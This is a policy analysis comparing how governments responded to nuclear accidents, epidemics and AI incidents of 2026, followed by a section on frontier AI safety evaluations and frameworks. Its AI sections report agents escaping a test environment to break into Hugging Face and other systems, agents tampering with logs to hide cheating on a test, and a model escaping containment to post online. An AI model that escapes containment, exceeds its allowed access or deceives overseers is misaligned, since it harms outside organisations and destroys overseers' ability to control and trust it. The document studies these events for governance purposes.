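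No treaty followed the accident. Some governments had noticed a gap in international law and proposed a way to fill it that required little of states, but too few of the others thought it urgent. The Option Space instead attributes the lack of a treaty to the accident having exposed gaps only in American regulation. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006) records that the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States asked the IAEA to convene governments to prepare a convention on nuclear safety and emergency help. The prevailing view was that a treaty would take too long, so experts wrote voluntary guidelines instead, one set in 1984 on helping other countries after an accident and another in 1985 on sharing information about radioactive releases that cross borders.

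Governments changed their minds after Chernobyl. The explosion on 26 April 1986 spread contamination as far as Scandinavia and Germany, and about 116,000 people initially had to leave their homes. On 21 May the IAEA's board decided to call a meeting of experts. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions between 21 July and 15 August. Governments adopted both in late September, and the first took effect on 27 October, six months after the accident.

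The Soviet Union did not disclose the full extent of the damage until 25 August, ten days after the experts had finished drafting a rule about warning neighbouring countries. To write that rule, the experts only needed to know that the fallout came from a Soviet reactor.

The conventions are narrow. A country has to report an accident only if radioactive material has escaped or probably will, and if the release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. Near misses therefore don't have to be reported. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional, which the lawyer Berthold Moser, in a chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume, calls a "regrettable omission". Under the second convention, a country asked for help only has to decide promptly whether it can give any. Neither convention restricts how anyone designs or runs a reactor. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear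 Safety After Chernobyl*, sees them as a considerable achievement but also as a sign of governments' determination to keep control of nuclear matters at home.

A treaty on reactor safety itself took eight years. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of June 1994 covers only civil power plants on land. Its members report on their plants every three years and question one another about the reports, but they face no penalty for poor safety. By 2005 every country with a working nuclear power plant had joined. Lawyers at the IAEA, who are not neutral, wrote in 2006 that experience had disproved early doubts about these reviews.

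The same accident led to a duty to warn within five months and a fairly weak safety treaty after eight years. The most likely reason is that warning the neighbours requires almost nothing of a government, while strict design rules could force it to close power stations.

Fukushima supports this explanation. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns there, and more than 160,000 people fled nearby towns, according to Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact*. The accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, said "business as usual" was impossible. He proposed mandatory safety reviews by experts from other countries and inspections of 10% of the world's plants within three years. Diplomats told Energy Daily that governments had weakened many of his proposals, mostly under American pressure. The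 plan the IAEA's board approved in September allowed inspectors to visit only "upon request", according to DW's *'Too weak'* (2011). Canada called the draft a "timid response", Claims Journal (2011) reported.

Switzerland then proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety with stricter rules on design and construction. The United States generated the most nuclear power and Russia exported the most reactors. Swissinfo reported that the two worked together against the amendment even while their relations were at a post-Cold War low over Ukraine. Opponents argued that it would get stuck in national parliaments, according to The Japan Times (2015). Countries with older reactors, especially the United States, also worried about having to shut them down, according to Hibbs (2015). In February 2015 the convention's 77 members unanimously adopted a declaration in place of the amendment.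 It endorsed the main Swiss ideas but, as Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* noted, was not binding.

Cross-border harm may explain part of the contrast with Chernobyl, because most of Fukushima's fallout landed in Japan or the Pacific. But governments had also already agreed on the cheap measures in 1986, so most of the remaining measures were expensive.

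The reactors also differed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* points out that the type of reactor strongly affects what people learn from an accident. Chernobyl's reactor had no protective steel and concrete shell, and hardly any other country had approved its design, so Western governments could treat the explosion as a Soviet problem. Fukushima's reactors were of an American type still in use elsewhere, so acting on the accident's lessons was more expensive for the countries that had to agree to them.

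### Three outbreaks

SARS, a respiratory disease, spread to about 30 countries in 2003. Two years later the WHO's members revised the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The revision strengthened those duties and the WHO's authority. The Option Space doesn't count it as a new treaty because it changed existing rules. But the regulations bind every member that does not opt out in time, so SARS led to binding rules for nearly every country without each parliament having to ratify them. It also helped that members had already asked for a revision in 1995.

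The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. Critics blamed the WHO for declaring an international emergency very late, and experts called for better coordination between countries. The WHO set up a new emergencies programme, but no binding agreement followed. The cause was clear and the virus crossed borders, so at least three of the five conditions were present. A treaty may have been a poor fit, because the 2005 regulations already required countries to report outbreaks, and the main failures were in funding, local health care and the WHO's own judgement. In addition, nearly all the deaths were in three poor countries that had little influence over what richer governments negotiated.

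COVID-19 hurt every country, but not equally. By one count cited in Emanuel (2024), more than a million people died because dozens of poor countries had almost no vaccine while some richer ones were giving booster doses. This inequality became a main argument for a pandemic treaty, but negotiators missed their May 2024 deadline. In the United States, all 49 Republican senators had demanded that President Biden withdraw support, calling the proposals "intolerable infringements" on American sovereignty, according to Think Global Health.

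The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after the United States had stayed out of the final talks. They managed this by leaving the hardest part, the details of the agreement's central exchange, to a later annex. Countries with outbreaks would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return they would get vaccines, drugs and technology. Think Global Health describes a minimum of 20% of production during a pandemic, half of it donated to the WHO and half sold at affordable prices. Chatham House's *The Pandemic Agreement may weaken, rather than strengthen multilateralism* (2025) objected that without the annex the agreement contained no clear or binding guarantees.

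The pandemic agreement is written to be binding, but more than six years after the pandemic began it is not in force because its annex is unfinished. No country can sign the agreement until members adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to WBHM's *The world now has its first ever pandemic treaty*. Members extended the talks in May 2026, and on 13 November they reaffirmed their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

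The pandemic annex talks have stalled over how to share benefits. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes an African proposal under which countries or regions would always keep control of samples and data, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract before getting access. Third World Network says rich countries are reluctant to accept a binding contract at that stage.

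*The Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* (Moon, 2026) reports that the United States has made separate deals with 24 countries in Africa and Latin America. These countries will share samples and data in exchange for an estimated $20 billion in health funding over five years. If companies can get the data through the United States, poorer countries lose much of their bargaining power at the WHO.

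The dispute over where the virus came from is not the main obstacle here. A rule for sharing vaccines would work the same way whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or spread from an animal, though a rule on laboratory safety would depend more on the answer. As with the Chernobyl conventions, how much governments need to know about the cause depends on what they are trying to agree on.

COVID-19 also led World Health Organization members to amend the International Health Regulations in 2024. The amendments took effect in September 2025. Changing existing rules was much quicker than writing a new treaty, although the amendments also avoided the hardest questions about vaccines.

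### Agreements made before the harm

Governments sometimes reach agreements before a disaster. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and sets aside disputes over who owns it. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining there, before anyone had started. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon.

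Fear still played a part, at least in the second treaty. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 had brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war, and within a year they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. But no disaster in Antarctica or in orbit had made either treaty urgent.

It helped that nobody had to close a profitable business. Each superpower gave up an activity it had not begun, in exchange for its rival doing the same. If mining companies had already been working in Antarctica in 1991, they would probably have fought the ban, much as owners of old reactors had reason to fight the Swiss amendment.

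### Comparing the cases

The table applies the five conditions to these cases and to tobacco, leaded petrol, ozone and climate change. Many of the entries are debatable.

| Case | Standing body | Clear cause | Harm crosses borders | Interests aligned | Affordable remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | National reform, voluntary guidelines |
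| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for warnings | Two narrow conventions |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Little | No | No | Non-binding plan and declaration |
| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Revised binding regulations |
| Ebola, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No new binding agreement |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Amended regulations; treaty not yet open for signature |
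| Tobacco | Yes | Yes | Little | Partly | Yes | Binding convention without enforcement |
| Leaded petrol | Mostly national | Disputed for decades | Little | Partly | Yes | National bans |
| Ozone | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes, but not ready | Enforced treaty |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Self-chosen targets without penalties |
| Antarctica | No | No harm yet | No harm yet | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty |
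| Outer space | Yes | No harm yet | No harm yet | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty |

Twelve cases can't show much about five conditions. Even if each condition were simply met or unmet, there would be 32 possible combinations, most of which never appear. Chernobyl met all five conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered. The Option Space also warns that its conditions overlap. It chose its cases partly because people who work on AI governance often mention them, so obscure outbreaks and treaties had little chance of being included.

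Hindsight also affects the entries. The Option Space says that DuPont already had profitable substitutes for CFCs when governments agreed to the ozone treaty, a claim Edward Parson disputes. It also says that Three Mile Island exposed no gap in international law, although three governments had asked for a convention. Both judgements make the conditions fit the outcomes more closely than the record supports, a mistake people can easily make when they already know whether a treaty followed.

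The table is more useful for identifying conditions that were not necessary, since governments reached some agreements without them. Twelve governments agreed on the Antarctic Treaty without a standing body, and the treaty had no permanent secretariat until 2004. A standing body probably makes agreement faster. The Option Space notes that governments spent nine years negotiating the Law of the Sea convention, and that even the fast-tracked Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months. But some warnings failed to produce agreements even though the IAEA or the WHO already existed.

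Agreement did not require a clear cause either, since governments signed the ozone treaty before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic hole. Cross-border harm was absent from the Antarctic case and mostly absent from tobacco. It may have mattered for nuclear power, because the IAEA's members preferred guidelines after Three Mile Island but accepted conventions after Chernobyl. However, Chernobyl was also a far worse accident, so comparing the two can't separate the effect of its size from that of its fallout crossing borders.

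Whether the remedy was affordable best distinguishes the warnings that led to agreements from those that did not. None of the binding agreements in the table required a sacrifice from the major powers that was large compared with what they expected to gain. By the estimates Sunstein used, the Kyoto Protocol would have required such a sacrifice from the United States, which stayed out. The remedy does not have to be ready when the agreement is made, since companies developed many of the replacements for CFCs after the treaty created a market for them.

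An affordable remedy is not enough to produce an agreement, though. A duty to warn neighbouring countries was just as cheap in 1982 as in 1986. Costs are also uncertain beforehand, and opponents have an interest in exaggerating them. If governments accept only cheap remedies, they may sign treaties that achieve little, as Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements predicts.

Aligned interests are the hardest condition to test. Governments don't need good relations to reach an agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals when they accepted the Antarctic, space and Chernobyl agreements. In 2015 the United States and Russia were aligned, and together they defeated the Swiss amendment. If "aligned" means that all the governments whose consent mattered wanted an agreement, then saying they were aligned is nearly the same as saying they reached one.

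Political alignment is an informative condition only if researchers measure interests before the negotiations, for example by estimating what each government and its main industries stand to gain or lose. White House economists did part of this for ozone. Such estimates might show that much of what people call political alignment depends on what the remedy costs and who pays for it.

A fairer sample would include every warning of a given kind, whether or not people remember it. One such sample is the eight international health emergencies that the WHO declared between 2009 and 2024, which included swine influenza, polio, Zika and mpox. Only COVID-19, by far the deadliest, led governments to negotiate a general pandemic treaty.

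## What did governments do after the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that acts on a computer by itself to complete a task. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot".

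Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. The cause was public within five days, whereas people argued for decades about whether tobacco and leaded petrol caused harm. But that speed depended on OpenAI's admission, and companies were slower to report some other incidents.

*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026), published by the Associated Press, lists the disclosures made over the next two months. On 30 July Anthropic said that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. It had found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. On 24 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony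 Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website for health statistics on 18 June, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. The next day OpenAI said that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though it had found no evidence of a break-in.

Several of these incidents happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so the increase in news in August and September was partly due to more disclosure rather than more incidents. OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May. OpenAI executives had reportedly known about it for weeks before Reuters revealed it on 4 September (Irwin, 2026, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*).

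### Congress

The White House said at first that it was monitoring the situation, and some senators wrote letters. Both reactions fall below the lowest level on the scale of response, which is a hearing or inquiry. On 22 July Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to build the means to shut their systems down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*).

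Congress had little working time left that year. Duball (2026), in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, counted 33 days after 21 July when both chambers would be working, and the Senate was in recess until 14 September.

On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Those working on it included Democrat Amy Klobuchar and two Republicans, Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz. Other senators had their own bills. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described proposals for a kill switch, a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and safety rules, but senators did not expect any of them to advance.

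By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stopped too. Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", and he and Klobuchar ruled out committee action before the November midterms (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Later that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers of frontier AI would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

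Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and said a federal law must also deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He also described AI as a race with China and warned against legislating hastily. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the elections on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The bill did not yet have a number and had not gone through a committee, so the objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted on it.

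On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, argued that companies should pay for any damage their systems cause. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, worried that many incidents might never become public. The hearing put useful evidence on the record but produced no commitments.

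### The accord and the task force

The White House's strongest response was a voluntary accord. President Trump signed it on 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised to set up internal controls and oversight teams, hire independent auditors and have a board committee review the auditors' findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

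Earlier that month, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). When reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing to go public would restrain themselves if it would lower their share price.

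The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, now oversees the accord. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reported on 4 October that the task force had no statutory authority. It began work in mid-October by telling AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton may also let the industry create its own body to set safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*).

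The American nuclear industry created a body of that kind after Three Mile Island, and it inspected plants rigorously. But it was backed by a federal regulator that could close plants, and AI companies face no such regulator.

On 3 December the task force announced deadlines for the companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold its first board review. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors' own work has no deadline. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to tell whether the auditor sees everything that matters or whether a bad finding changes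 what the company does.

Some of the companies had also promised to slow down. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access to its systems. Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but did not make the same commitment. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and held back a new one, GPT-6.1 Astra.

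Lau and colleagues report that four customers of the companies filed a proposed class action, arguing that coordinating the slowdown breaks antitrust law. Whether or not they win, competition law could make it harder for the companies to solve a collective action problem without a government rule, because it exists to stop rival firms from agreeing to hold back.

### Courts and state governments

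Two states and a nonprofit took OpenAI to court without waiting for Congress to act. Lau and colleagues report that in September Florida sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law. OpenAI said that suit had no merit. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

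The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in mid-October that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the inquiry began over the summer and concerned possible violations of consumer protection law.

These cases are hard to place on the scale because a court order binds only the company that loses, but the order Florida wants would restrict OpenAI far more than the accord does. The cases could also make internal documents public, as lawsuits against cigarette companies did, though that took decades.

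California did pass binding laws. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that created state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Legislators had introduced both in 2025, so the attack did not prompt the proposals, though it may have made them easier to sign. The laws mainly determine who is qualified to check AI systems, a much weaker measure than limiting what companies may build.

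### Other governments

In late September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Like the hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the duty to warn after Chernobyl, the channel requires very little of either government. Trump made clear that he did not want to go much further.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework with independent oversight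 within a year. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. His office said Britain would pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | California laws on AI evaluators and auditors | 4, in one state |
| Late September | US–China agreement on an incident channel | 3 |
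| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | 2 |
| 30 September | Senate hearing | 1 |
| October | Task force starts work | 2 |
| October | FTC confirms its inquiry | 1 |
| 9 November | Paris Call | 3 |
| 23 November | UN appeal for a global framework | None yet |
| 30 November | Britain's proposed compact | None yet |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | 2 |

Some stricter rules already existed. Europe had ratified an AI treaty in May, and parts of the European Union's AI law took effect on 2 August, on a timetable set before the attack. In the United States, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills on 4 December, none of which would pre-empt stronger state laws. Congress had not passed any of them.

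### Did the attack cause the response?

American politicians had become more worried about AI before July. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Klonick reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public use. Trump also issued an executive order on voluntary testing in the same period, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

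Warner also published a package of AI bills on 21 July, including one on testing models before release. OpenAI admitted its part in the attack the same day, as *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026) notes, so Warner's staff must have written most of the package without knowing about it.

The attack alone does not seem to explain how governments responded. August was fairly quiet, which the recess partly explains, but the largest burst of activity came in September, after several more events. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Gold credited the resignation with getting lawmakers' attention. Amodei's essay followed within days, and OpenAI's disclosure about government websites came four days before the White House accord.

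Some of these later events were connected to the attack. OpenAI found its agents' visits to government websites during a review of unexpected behaviour, and reporters had more reason to ask companies about past tests. The attack probably mattered a good deal by bringing other incidents to light. That would fit the flood research described earlier, in which change followed several events rather than one.

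The midterm elections created pressure both for and against a stronger response. Politicians wanted something to offer worried voters, and Bernie Sanders later said AI had become a major campaign issue across the country. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. A company that expects stricter laws has a reason to sign a mild accord first, much as cigarette companies accepted a weak warning label in 1965. Unlike that label, the accord gives companies no legal protection from stronger rules.

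An approaching election can also be a reason to wait. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing between the election and January. A party that expects to control the next Congress may get a better law by refusing to compromise in this one, even if it thinks the danger is urgent.

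Congressional committees disagreed about who should lead. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, relays a late-November New York Times report that both parties' efforts to regulate AI were gaining momentum but these disputes were slowing them. In September, Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed a select committee on AI with power to subpoena executives.

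*What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that earlier incidents drew little reaction. In one, a group of hackers used Claude to carry out much of an attack. In another, Mythos escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages before Anthropic announced the model in April. The weak reaction is compatible with Bullock's account, because officials were alarmed by Mythos's hacking ability rather than its escape. The July attack involved many more agents and an outside company that announced the break-in itself, and it came when politicians were already paying attention. One rough comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

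### What did the attack show?

People also disagreed about what kind of failure the attack was. Klonick, a law professor, divides the early reactions into three groups. Some people, including the head of Hugging Face, admired what the agents could do. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction saw the same abilities as a threat. Many security specialists blamed OpenAI, which had lowered the models' safeguards for the test. One of them, Dan Guido, called the attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

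Klonick mostly agrees with the security specialists. Klonick argues that OpenAI's apology, made shortly before the company sold shares to the public, advertised its models by describing them as too capable to contain. In Klonick's view, that description also directed Congress towards the wrong remedy, a kill switch, which is meant for a machine that is too powerful. The attack showed instead that the company had disabled its own safeguards and had no outside oversight. Klonick would require incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their tests, security standards for those tests and liability for harm to outsiders. Most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and the attack began with such models.

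Other critics object to the idea of rogue agents. *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* describes the attack as people using and abusing software, at a new scale and speed. It cites a security group that observed the agents taking inefficient routes and behaving clumsily. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) agrees that OpenAI turned a major security failure into publicity, but considers the implications real, because modern models can do what people ask in ways nobody wants.

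Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, took the more alarmed view at the Senate hearing. "These are our warning shots," he said. "Next time, we may not be so lucky." Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. This disagreement fits Gwern's description of "warning shot" as a conclusion rather than a fact.

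Some of the evidence came out after Klonick's article was published on 29 July. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that the agents had spent days trying to hide how they were cheating on the test, partly by interfering with logs. Poor containment explains how they reached Hugging Face, but not why they hid what they were doing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

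The evidence from other companies supports Klonick more. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all occurred in tests run by the same startup, Irregular, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. These incidents look much more like ordinary engineering mistakes.

The dispute may not matter much for some policies. Someone who blames careless companies and someone who fears uncontrollable models can both want incident reports and outside audits. Warner's bill and the AI Kill Switch Act would both require companies to report incidents. The two camps would find it harder to agree on a pause in development, because a pause makes little sense if better test environments would solve the problem.

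### The argument about China

The most common argument against strict rules was that China would not adopt them. Trump said the AI race had a winner and a loser, with no "second place". At the hearing, Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if the United States did, and the Democrat Gary Peters also worried about a competitive disadvantage. Gallego doubted this, asking why a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy.

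At least part of the opposition to Warner's bill came from a domestic dispute over who should regulate AI and how strictly. Fear of being the only country to hold back, a classic reason for free riding, can't explain all of it. Cruz's complaints about the Commerce Department and state laws would apply even if China adopted identical rules. A duty to report incidents would hardly slow an American company down, although the 45 days of access before release might.

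### Public opinion and harm to children

Lack of public support was probably not the main obstacle. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed development. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't show whether support changed.

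Quinnipiac's question about daily life makes a better comparison. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to do them more harm than good, and in the later poll more than half did. Opinion seems to have worsened, but the change over such a long period could have many causes, including chatbots, jobs and data centres. The surveys also do not show how many people would change their vote over AI.

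Harm to children from chatbots led to state laws more readily. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. In September 2026 Newsom signed 13 more bills on children's safety online. One, known as Adam's Law, requires operators of companion chatbots to have crisis protocols and parental controls and to undergo outside child safety audits. Tech Policy Press reported that eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

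Voters understand a named child and grieving parents much more easily than an intrusion into a company's servers. Governments likewise protected painters from lead long before they protected people who breathed exhaust fumes. The remedies also differ, since parental controls cost AI companies little and do not restrict how capable their next model can be. But laws can pass without such victims, as California's laws on AI evaluators and auditors did.

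Cruz, who blocked Warner's bill, voted for a strict bill by Hawley on chatbots and children. The politics of such a bill are easier, but Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* suggests that passing one could let members of Congress say they have acted on AI while action on cyberattacks and the larger risks stays deadlocked.

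## Do the results of AI model evaluations change policy?

Much of the evidence about the dangers of frontier AI comes from tests, many of which companies run on their own models. Alarming results have repeatedly led companies to add safeguards, and sometimes to delay or restrict a release. The US government has acted mainly in response to results showing that a model could hack.

A test result is weaker political evidence than a disaster, partly because there are no victims to testify before a committee. Test results are also reported in technical terms. In December 2025 OpenAI warned that its next models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of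 text. In November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. A legislator can see that the score nearly tripled in three months, but would struggle to say what either number means for the security of a hospital's computers.

Test settings are artificial, so a score can also exaggerate a model's skill, sometimes because the model remembers the answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, a model the company was then preparing to release, scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 more recent flaws.

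The organisation testing an AI model is often its developer, or depends on the developer for money or access. Tobacco and lead companies used their control of research to play down harm. AI companies have published alarming results about their own products, which ought to make those results more believable. But Klonick's complaint about OpenAI's apology applies here, because calling a model dangerously capable also advertises it. Outsiders could help check the results by repeating the tests, but they usually need the company's permission to test an unreleased model.

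### How the frameworks work

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy that defines which test results require which safeguards. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks.

Each framework sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company treats it as more dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

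For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target from only a general goal.

On paper this is a trigger, a rule set in advance that a specific finding requires a specific action. In practice the company judges whether the model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, a group of the company's own leaders advises on both judgements.

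### What the companies did

| Date | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would substantially help people make weapons such as biological ones | Released it with stricter safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology | Released it with stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treated a model as High for cybersecurity for the first time | Released it and strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later model |
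| April 2026 | Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at hacking | Gave access only to selected organisations |
| August 2026 | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity | Paused some work on it and delayed parts of its release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical | Released it with stronger safeguards and limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities |

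In May 2025 and August 2026, the companies acted because they could not rule out a danger, without waiting for proof. This is roughly the opposite of the Kehoe rule for leaded petrol. All of these models still reached at least some customers. The record also comes from the companies themselves, so it would not include a worrying result that a company had not disclosed.

OpenAI's model Astra is the best-documented case. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI decided it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. By 1 September, OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. In tests led by experts, the model had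 found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. When testers tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in twelve for OpenAI's other safeguards to catch. So even the highest level in the framework allows a release if the company itself considers its safeguards sufficient.

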